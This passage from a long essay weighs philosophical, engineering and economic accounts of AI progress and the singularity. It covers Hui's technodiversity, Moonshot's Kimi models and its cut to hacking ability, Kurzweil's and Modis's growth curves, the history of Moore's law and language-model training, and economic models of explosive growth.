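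Hui's term *cosmotechnics* belongs to the antithesis. He defines it as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities" and holds that there are many kinds. Simondon wanted to reconcile culture with technology, while anthropologists such as Philippe Descola wanted to overcome the opposition between culture and nature. In *On Cosmotechnics*, Hui (2017) proposes the concept as a way to bring these two projects together.

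Hui's best-known example comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy. A butcher named Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it is still sharp. Good butchers replace their knives every year because they cut through tendons, and bad ones every month because they hack at bones. Pao Ding guides the blade through the gaps between the joints. He credits this to his grasp of the *Dao*, the way of things, which matters more to him than his skill or his tool. The duke who hears this explanation says it has taught him how to live. Hui takes the story to show a tradition in which perfecting the tool is not enough to perfect a technique.

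The story is better evidence of a different understanding of technique than of a different technology. A butcher with no interest in the Dao could learn the same cuts, and the ox has the same joints in any culture. Vaccari, who uses Hui's concept, allows for this in his reading of Simondon, in which the physical limits of technology are the same for everyone but cultures give machines different meanings and fit them into different practices. Hui's antithesis is the stronger claim that cosmologies shape technology itself. Hui grants that an ancient story is only a starting point, and that a full account would have to follow the idea through Chinese history.

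Hui wants cultures to take over modern technology and develop it in different directions, rather than reject it or bring back the past. He calls this *technodiversity*, and in his 2023 essay on ChatGPT he pairs it with biodiversity and "noodiversity", the diversity of ways of thinking. He also points out that in physics, acceleration means any change in velocity, including its direction, so a car that turns a corner at a steady speed is accelerating. People who kept this in mind would not assume that faster change must continue in the same direction.

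There is little evidence of such turns in today's AI industry. China is Hui's main case, and Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, resembles its American rivals. Like models from many American companies, it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only some parts of the network. It has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Moonshot took a somewhat different technical path because US export controls had cut Chinese developers off from the most advanced chips, not because of cosmology. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not simply add computing power: "That forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency." According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), American companies then used the results. Cursor built a coding agent with help from Kimi, and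 Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data for its own.

Influence may also have run the other way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable and of having access to Nvidia chips that the export controls cover. If he is right, the two countries' models are even more closely related. Either way, the shortage of chips led Moonshot to pursue much the same goal by a different method, and it is hard to find anything specifically Chinese in the design.

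Hui can reply that he never denied this uniformity. He wrote in 2017 that the West's technical advantage had allowed it to impose its technology on Asia, so the spread of one kind of machine may reflect Western power rather than a lack of alternatives. Historical evidence partly supports him. *No True Scotland*, an essay on technological divergence, argues that surprising cases from premodern societies should make us think more technical paths were viable than we would naively assume. The Incas, for example, ran an empire with records kept on knotted cords. The essay also asks whether such cases tell us much about modern technology. The Incas developed their methods without contact with Europe or Asia, while AI companies can read each other's papers the day they appear.

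The organizers of ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity*, a symposium on Hui's ideas, see AI moving away from technodiversity. A few companies in a few places dominate the field, and projects to build more diverse kinds of AI are short of computing power and training data. The organizers ask whether centralization is a technical necessity or a way to concentrate power. They also observe that Hui's latest book, on AI, mentions neither cosmotechnics nor technodiversity. Several technical futures may still be possible, but building a different one will require both access to chips and a different cosmology.

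### Competition without a cosmic force

All these critics have to answer the argument that competition can make technology hard to stop, even if technology has no will, destiny or place in evolution. The political scientist Allan Dafoe described this argument in "On Technological Determinism" (2015) and called it *military–economic adaptationism*. Some technologies give the states or companies that adopt them an advantage over their rivals. Those that refuse tend to lose wars or customers, and then copy the winners or disappear. Over time, most of the survivors use the technology, including many that would have preferred a world without it.

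Japan illustrates this. In 1795, as Hui recounts, Kant praised China and Japan for restricting contact with European traders. Japan kept its restrictions until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. Within about twenty years, a new Japanese government had built a railway and was training a conscript army with Western weapons. Many of the people who made these decisions disliked Western influence and hoped Western weapons would protect them from it.

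Dafoe also explains why both sides in the debate over determinism can find good evidence. Over centuries and across the world, competition removes many alternatives, so history looks determined. Over a few years in a single company, people have real choices, and their interests and beliefs matter a great deal. Kelly could therefore be right that some society would have developed electric power sooner or later, and Vaccari is still right to ask who decided to release a particular product this year.

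This argument weakens the charge that people who call AI hard to stop are mystifying it. Those who point to competition, as the 2023 open letter did, name a cause that others can examine. But the argument gives much less support to the singularity narrative. Competition spreads whatever gives an advantage under current conditions. That need not be superintelligence, and people can change some of those conditions through law and treaties.

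Such attempts have a mixed record. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, so rivalry had not forced it to keep every weapon it could build. Most countries later joined a treaty that bans these weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme, so an agreement that nobody can check may restrain only honest states. If competition is the main cause, the remedy is agreements with inspections, and neither data dignity nor desacralizing would provide them.

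Competition is also a convenient excuse. When a company says "someone else would build it anyway", outsiders can ask whether any rival is able to build it and intends to. The excuse is weakest when the company is well ahead of its rivals, because then it is setting the pace of development itself.

### What Moonshot left out

A decision by Moonshot in October 2026 is a small test of these arguments. Moonshot publishes the *weights* of its Kimi models, the numbers that make up a trained network, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. In July, the British and American government bodies that test AI, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), had tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks and found it well behind the best American models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest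 models succeeded on 20 on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it unusual for a launch announcement to explain how a company had measured and deliberately reduced such an ability. Moonshot made the change before publishing the weights because it could not recall them afterwards.

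Moonshot could have released a model that was better at hacking and chose not to, which is a clear exception to the rule that people will do whatever is technically possible. The company announced the decision itself, so nobody had to uncover who made it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the decision alongside growing fear that more autonomous AI would speed up hacking. Public pressure may therefore have played a part, though the timing alone cannot show that the government tests in July led to the change.

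The cut was modest. The previous model had scored 33 per cent on the test, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, such as finding mistakes in code, and Moonshot wanted a model that programs well. If so, the case fits the views of Simondon's followers better than those of Ellul or Lanier. The overlap in skills limited what the designers could remove without damaging their product, but they still decided how much to remove.

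Competition did not test the decision much either. Most customers pay for help with programming and office work rather than for working attacks, and Constantin reports that Moonshot says K3.1 Pro rivals the top American models at coding. Under Dafoe's argument, a company should run into trouble if it gives up something its customers want, but Moonshot gave up very little that its customers want. Its choice also doesn't bind anyone else. Other developers can publish models with the attack material left in, and anyone with enough computing power can try to train K3.1 Pro on the material that Moonshot removed.

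## The development of chips and language models as a test

Vaccari holds that people who see machines as signs of where technology is heading overlook how engineers developed them. One way to test this claim is to compare what Kurzweil's history of computing explains with what a history of chips explains. Computing is a hard case for the critics because computing power has grown roughly exponentially for decades.

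### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that evolution speeds itself up because each stage uses the more capable methods that the previous stage produced, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, so the rate of growth itself grows, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

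Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows how much computing a thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation, would buy with each machine. The machines belong to five *paradigms*: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off as engineers reach its limits, and then another takes over. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

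In the mathematical model in Kurzweil's essay, computer power, V, is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes the growth exponential. If spending also rises exponentially, growth becomes double exponential. Kurzweil's assumptions do imply this, although the formula he prints for this case gives slower growth, with an exponent that rises with the square of time. The model assumes that a given amount of computing always adds knowledge at the same rate, however much people already know, and it includes engineers and factories only as spending.

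Kurzweil predicted that in about 2023, a thousand dollars would buy as much computing as one human brain performs, which he estimated at 20 million billion calculations per second. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, computing per dollar has fallen a hundredfold short of his forecasts by his own data. Over two decades, that shortfall means each doubling took about a year and a half instead of a year. Growth stayed exponential, but the growth rate did not rise as he had predicted.

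This matters for the date of 2045, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces largely to hardware trends, combined with a guess about how much computing it would take to transform society. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) presents the law as a supposed proof that the singularity is inevitable, but a growth rate that people have already had to revise cannot prove that.

Progress in computing may also have been less smooth than Kurzweil's fitted curve. In a 2007 study covering a century and a half of computing, the economist William Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster growth afterwards. Kurzweil's curve shows no break in those years, when governments began paying for electronic machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells.

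### The countdown chart

*The Singularity Is Near* also contains a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis gives how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next one, which ranges from two billion years to fourteen years. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the corner.

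The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the line stopped some decades before the present, and extended it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he wrote that the singularity should by this reckoning be on the doorstep, not forty years away. Kelly generalized the objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from his online book *The Technium*. Someone who drew the same chart in 1800 would have found the line running to 1800. (Kelly gives the job to Benjamin Franklin, who had been dead for ten years.)

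The reason is how the chart measures time. On such a line, the gap after each event is roughly a fixed fraction of the time between that event and "now". Gaps that shrink in this way add up to a finite total, so infinitely many events would fit before "now". Kelly and Kurzweil both describe the trend as exponential, but exponential growth never reaches infinity at a particular date. The date here is the one from which the author counts backwards. The gap after a past event also cannot be longer than the time since that event, because the next event has happened too, so the points have to crowd into the corner wherever the author puts it. Moving "now" by two centuries would not visibly shift events from millions of years ago, and someone in 1800 would have filled the last stretch with recent events of their own.

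Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that people may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and only after checking that new paradigms are available to continue the growth. He is right that the chart cannot be extended into the future, because dates after "now" would be negative numbers, which have no logarithms. But this also means that the chart cannot count down to anything. Kurzweil says it is meant only to show that evolution and technology have accelerated. He also says that "singularity" refers to an event horizon, not infinite growth.

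Even the acceleration depends on who chooses the events. Kurzweil responds to this objection in the book by combining fifteen lists of events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined points scatter more widely but show the same trend.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected these lists for his own research, writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. He had added the dates to one list himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Modis also suggests that memory alone could produce the pattern, since people remember more of what happened recently. For example, an acquaintance once told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. Combining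 lists helps cancel out their compilers' individual mistakes, but it cannot remove a bias that all the compilers share.

Modis's own lists show how imprecise the dates are. In 2012, he put the emergence of *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, reverses the order, putting fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. This hardly changes the trend line on a logarithmic chart that covers billions of years. The chart is too coarse to show such errors, so it is also useless for dating anything in this century.

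### Modis and the S-curve

Modis rejects the singularity because he thinks every exponential trend in nature is the beginning of an S-curve. He usually models this with the *logistic* curve, in which growth is proportional both to the growth achieved so far and to the growth that remains. For example, if a fenced field holds X rabbits and has enough grass to support M, their number grows at a rate proportional to X(M − X). While X is small, M − X hardly changes and the curve looks exponential, but growth slows as the grass runs out. When X reaches 13 per cent of M, an exponential forecast is too high by about 15 per cent, and Modis thinks most people would then notice the difference. A trend that still looks exponential may therefore have only about a sevenfold increase left.

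The ceiling of an S-curve is almost impossible to estimate from its early part, so a technology that follows one may still have a millionfold increase left. Kurzweil agrees that single technologies follow S-curves but says that new ones will keep replacing them. Modis replies that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. This may be true in the very long run, but forecasters need to know when the larger curve will level off.

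Modis has often been too cautious in predicting when growth will level off. In 2012, he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before it levelled off. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, a larger chip of a different kind, had 80 billion in 2022, about 26 times as many. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years, with further growth only later. By 2022, well over half of the people there were online. He used American oil production as a model case of an S-curve shortly before fracking roughly doubled the country's annual output. In each case the ceiling rose, which broadly fits Kurzweil's account of new paradigms.

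Modis's forecasts of milestones did somewhat better. From the 28 clusters of events in his lists, he calculated that an exponential trend would produce new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018 and infinite change by about 2023, while an S-curve would produce the next milestone in 2033 and another in 2078. His update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that the early milestones never came. Modis now counts AI as a milestone, dates it to 2023 and expects the next cluster around 2050, with the growth of complexity at or near its peak.

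By that dating, 28 years separate AI from the internet. The exponential trend had implied 14 years and the S-curve 38, so neither was close. Modis reports that his latest S-curve fits the data very well, but he has no separate measure of complexity. He assumes that all milestones are equally important and calculates the change each brought as 1 divided by the gap before the next milestone. Nearly all of the total change then comes from the last four gaps, too few to show that a peak has arrived.

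### Chips, part by part

The engineering version begins with costs. Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, explains in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but also makes a defect more likely to ruin the chip. At any given time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components, which in 1965 was 50. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it for ten years, with a doubling every year, to predict 65,000 components in 1975. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that the number actually doubled nine times instead of ten.

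In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines for about 32. Another factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", as designers wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring. Moore saw no reason why chips should stop getting larger or lines finer. But designers had little wasted space left, and he thought they could gain another factor of four at most. He therefore predicted that doubling would soon take two years instead of one.

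Nothing in the overall line pointed to this slowdown. Moore foresaw it because he knew which processes had produced the line and which of them was nearly exhausted. This is strong evidence for the critics, since simply extending the line would have overestimated growth over the following ten years by a factor of 32.

Chips soon had too many transistors for people to lay out by hand. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022), a software researcher's post on the blog The Shape of Code, argues that without design software, growth would have stopped in the early 1980s at about 150,000 transistors, because companies would have had to hire exponentially more engineers. Kurzweil also cites design software as an example of one generation of technology helping to create the next, and the detailed history supports his mechanism on this point.

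Smaller transistors were also faster and needed less power. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers reduced a transistor's dimensions and voltage together, its power consumption would fall in proportion to its area. Each generation of chips could then have twice as many transistors, run about 40 per cent faster and use no more power in total.

This *Dennard scaling* ended between about 2005 and 2007. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives two physical reasons. Engineers struggled to reduce the voltage below one volt, and the insulation beneath the gate (the electrode that switches a transistor on and off) leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Transistors kept shrinking, but clock speeds stopped rising.

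Designers responded by putting several processors, or *cores*, on each chip. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, calculated that this would not help for long, because chips would soon use so much power that more than half of their area would have to stay switched off. Common programs would run only about eight times faster by 2024. Programs gained most if they could split their work into thousands of small, similar calculations, which graphics chips, developed for video games, did well. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced much of the field to adopt deep learning. This shift in chip design determined which kinds of software would flourish, but it is hard to see on a chart of computing per dollar.

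Chipmakers also needed a new kind of light to draw finer lines. For years, they had printed circuits using ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML built machines that use *extreme ultraviolet* light, at 13.5 nanometres. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and mirrors in a vacuum direct it, because air and glass would absorb it. Researchers had begun this work in the 1980s. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped to pay for its research. Kurzweil had expected lithography to stop getting finer by 2019, but chips made with the new light went on sale at about that time.

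ASML's newest machines cost about 350 million euros each. In March 2025, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to 165 billion dollars for six chip factories, packaging plants and a research centre. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

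### A forecast that organized an industry

A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and testing equipment, which come from different companies. A company that finishes a lens two years before the matching chemicals are ready earns nothing from it in the meantime. Suppliers therefore needed a shared date to work towards, and Moore's law gave them one. In the early 1990s, the American industry began to publish roadmaps of what each part of the process would have to achieve by which year. An international version, which marked problems with no known solution in red, followed and lasted until 2016. Each company had a reason to meet the dates as long as it expected the others to meet them, so Moore's law came true partly because people believed it.

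The historian Cyrus Mody therefore regards Moore's law more as a self-fulfilling prophecy than as a prediction. In *The Long Arm of Moore's Law*, he describes how the semiconductor industry's need for money, people and institutions also changed American science, as companies cut back on basic research and universities moved closer to the market. Mollick (2006) argues that foreign competition helped establish the law as a fact in the industry. Moore himself said that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

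The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called economics "an engine, not a camera", because its theories change markets as well as describe them. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares Moore's law to such theories, but adds that materials limit how fast engineers can learn to make things smaller. Around 2001, Intel's managers predicted processors running at ten gigahertz or more within the decade, but belief in the forecast could not stop electrons from leaking through the insulation. People have also changed the law to suit events. Modis points out that the doubling time was originally one year, that the Intel executive David House made it eighteen months, and that Moore settled on two years.

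Kurzweil knew of this explanation in 2001. He quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals, and then asks whether there is "something more profound going on". He answers that Moore's law is one result of technology, which he sees as an evolutionary process. Here he comes close to mystification, because he passes over an available explanation for a grander one that names no companies or decisions. His reason is that computing became cheaper for decades before anyone made chips or published roadmaps. That is a good reason to look for other causes of the earlier growth, such as a lasting demand for calculation, but Isaac could still be right about the chip industry.

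Hui applies the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to AI, writing that the technology industry keeps announcing the end of particular jobs while it works to replace people. Vaccari makes a similar claim about the singularity as a whole. But the law of accelerating returns lacks the specifications that meant a chip roadmap could coordinate companies, such as the resolution a lens maker had to reach and the year it was needed. The law may persuade investors to pay for AI, which is a weaker influence and harder to measure.

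### How people build a language model

AI companies have something closer to Moore's line. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's errors in predicting the next word fall smoothly as its size, its training data and the computing used to train it increase. Companies could then estimate how much better a larger model would be at this before paying to train it. As with chips, the smooth line results from many separate pieces of work.

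The *transformer*, the design behind nearly all language models, came from eight researchers working on translation at Google in 2017. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. Its designers thus benefited from hardware that others had developed for games.

Companies trained language models mostly on text that people had written for other purposes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

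Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Over one 54-day period, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times, about once every three hours, and the engineers had to build systems that could recover each time. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and that a typical AI data centre uses as much as 100,000 households.

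A network that has only learned to predict text is not yet a useful assistant, because it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers correct this in *post-training*. In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers. People preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3, even though the new model had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

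Hui points out that workers in developing countries do much of this checking for low pay, unseen by the people who use the product. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI. Since then, companies have also begun to hire doctors, lawyers and programmers. Users do not see these professionals either, but Mercor, which recruits them, said in 2025 that it paid an average of more than 85 dollars an hour.

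Developers can also train models for some tasks without human judgements. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct answers, which a computer could check. The training included no examples of reasoning written by people, yet the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. People had still written the problems and the text used to train the underlying model, but this result is a counterexample to the claim that every improvement depends on hidden workers.

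Researchers have tried to separate the sources of progress in language models, as Moore did for chips. By one estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to have come from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing used. The overall figure therefore hides one large redesign, which became so valuable only because companies were willing to pay for enormous models.

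### What each history gets right

Kurzweil's curve does not show why growth slowed after 1975, why clock speeds stopped rising, or which programs benefited from the chips that came next. It also leaves out the few companies that the most advanced chips depend on and the people who write and check training data. A government that wants to build a chip industry or decide whether authors deserve payment needs to know this.

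But a total always leaves out its parts, which is not in itself a fault. A thermometer gives the temperature of a room without describing the motion of each molecule. Kurzweil also knows that people produced the trend. He writes that each point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and finds it remarkable that such chaotic processes lead to smooth results. He discusses transistors and lithography at length, so his belief in the singularity did not make him lose interest in machines.

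The curve also helped Kurzweil foresee developments that a history of components would probably not have revealed. Engineers in 2001 could list the obstacles to smaller transistors but not all the solutions. Kurzweil predicted that computing would keep getting cheaper after any one method reached its limit, as it did when clock speeds stalled. When most AI researchers were working on other methods, he expected the calculations that neural networks use to become the dominant kind and to cost far less than conventional ones. He also wrote that computers would be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature.

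He was much less successful in predicting how engineers would create intelligent software. He thought the most promising way was to copy the design of the brain, and he expected tiny robots to scan brains from the inside by 2030. He could estimate fairly well from the trend how much computing power people would have, but the design that made the best use of it came from a project on translation.

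Simondon's idea of concretization, in which parts come to serve several functions and support one another, might describe this history better. But Simondon wrote little about computers or software beyond remarks on early calculating machines. In *Penser le « numérique » avec Gilbert Simondon*, Alioui (2025) set out to explain why Simondon ignored them, and concludes that digital computing is one particular use of technology and not a universal advance.

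Some episodes fit the concept well. In the late 1960s, engineers began to use a transistor's gate as a stencil while they made the regions on either side of it. The gate then controlled the current and also set the position of those regions, so engineers no longer had to line them up separately. Many of the improvements that Moore called cleverness were of this kind, and they contributed more to the growth before 1975 than larger chips or finer lines did. Such improvements then nearly ran out, which resembles what Simondon calls saturation.

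After 1975, chips went from tens of thousands of components to tens of billions, mostly because engineers made transistors smaller. In Dennard's scheme, engineers shrink all the parts together and leave the relations among them unchanged, so Simondon would have to treat this as minor improvement despite its large effect.

The transformer is also an awkward case. Earlier translation networks had one part that read words in order and another, called attention, that picked out the relevant ones. The transformer's designers dropped the first part and let attention do both jobs, which looks like concretization. But they then had to add a signal to mark word order, which the older design had supplied without an extra part. Simondon's test of whether the parts interfere with one another is also hard to apply, because researchers understand only some of what the parts of a trained network do.

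Concretization is therefore most useful for explaining why a particular redesign worked, though engineers can give the same explanation in their own terms, as Moore did in 1975. A history that also covers costs, physical limits and agreements between companies can explain why a new generation of chips arrived every two years, which Simondon's concept cannot.

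## The singularity in economic models

When economists discuss a singularity, they usually mean an explosion in the growth of national income or of the technology behind it. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any date. In the second, called a finite-time singularity, output becomes infinite on a definite date. They think Kurzweil expects the first kind and Vinge the second.

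Neither kind of economic singularity requires conscious machines, uploaded minds or a final stage of history. The term refers to a property of a curve, whereas Vaccari and the other philosophers object to a story about what machines mean and where they lead.

In 1960, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, and about 8.3 billion people were alive that day. The economist Michael Kremer later explained that such a curve fits the distant past well because more people produced more inventions, which could then feed more people. This feedback ended in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow because people who could have afforded more children had fewer.

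### How growth can reach infinity

The simplest model that allows both steady and explosive growth is

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and k is a constant. The number e measures how strongly existing technology speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is kA^e.

If e is 0, the growth rate is k however advanced the technology, so growth is exponential. At 2 per cent a year, A doubles about every 35 years and never reaches infinity. If e is below 0, the growth rate falls as technology advances.

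If e is above 0, each improvement raises the growth rate. We can find when A becomes infinite by adding up the time that every small improvement takes, from the starting level upwards. The total is finite and equals 1/(e × g), where g is the starting growth rate. If e = 1 and growth starts at 2 per cent a year, A becomes infinite after 1/0.02, or 50, years. The first doubling takes 25 years, by which time growth has reached 4 per cent. The next takes 12.5 years, the one after that takes 6.25, and all the doublings together take 50 years.

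With e = 0.1, the same formula gives 500 years. Each doubling takes only about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and after a century the growth rate has risen from 2 to 2.5 per cent. An economist living in that century would have trouble telling this curve from an exponential one.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is that the curve might fit well for a while before something stops the growth. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, which Kurzweil thought more plausible than a finite-time singularity.

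### Why automating research matters

As long as people do the research, their number limits how fast technology improves. A simple version of the model that Aghion and colleagues use is dA/dt = S × A^φ, where S is the number of researchers and φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If S is constant, comparing this with the first equation gives e = φ − 1. Growth therefore explodes only if φ is above 1. That condition is difficult to meet because ideas in many fields have become harder to find.

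Now suppose that machines do all the research. Better technology raises output, part of the output pays for more machines, and those machines do more research. If the number of machines rises in proportion to A, it can replace S, and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1+φ). Automation has then raised e by one, to φ, so growth explodes whenever φ is above 0. In the full model, machines take time to accumulate, which delays the explosion but does not change this condition.

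Automating ordinary production would also speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines do all the work of production, including making more machines. The supply of workers then no longer limits growth, and the economy can expand as fast as it can build machines.

Even complete automation of research would not produce a singularity if φ is 0 or less. Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas become harder to find, and AI could help with only the first. Human scientists have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their subject, and a machine could read far more than they can. The second reason is that researchers may have made the easiest discoveries first, in which case better researchers would not change which discoveries are left to make.

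### Weak links

Most economists who doubt an explosion point to work that machines cannot do, or cannot do much better than before. How much this work limits growth depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the two are complements. For example, a hospital with perfect scheduling software still needs somebody to wash the patients.

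When tasks are complements, output depends mostly on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues compare computing, which has become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, with power stations, whose efficiency has risen modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. Even if a superintelligence were infinitely good at some tasks, total output would remain finite if it could not improve the others. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this reasoning to physical work. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated, people will still be needed, even with unlimited computing power.

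Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much national income would rise if machines became infinitely productive at only some tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of income, income would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinite productivity in software would raise income by about 2 per cent.

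Cognitive work that a computer might do accounts for perhaps a third of income. Making that work infinitely productive would raise income by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by half if σ is 0.5. Income would more than triple at 0.75 and become infinite at 1. The predicted gain can therefore be modest or explosive depending on σ, which economists find hard to measure.

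These figures are for a fixed set of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios in which machines take over more tasks over time, including research tasks. In the first, machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate they have in American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth then reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

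The second simulation shows how much weak links matter. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent and feedback equivalent to an e of 1.06. With these values, the simple formula predicts infinity after about 23 years, whereas the full model takes about 40 years to reach it.

If machines can never do the last 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 per cent a year. Yet for 75 years in their slower simulation, people could not tell from growth statistics whether they were living in this economy or one that automates everything.

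The estimates of past automation behind these simulations are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the lowest estimate of the machines' advantage in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Fast and slow forecasts

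Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops, in which discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, a singularity follows within six years. The model includes bottlenecks, but these do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a finite-time explosion from a different loop, in which data help firms to automate and automation helps them to gather more data.

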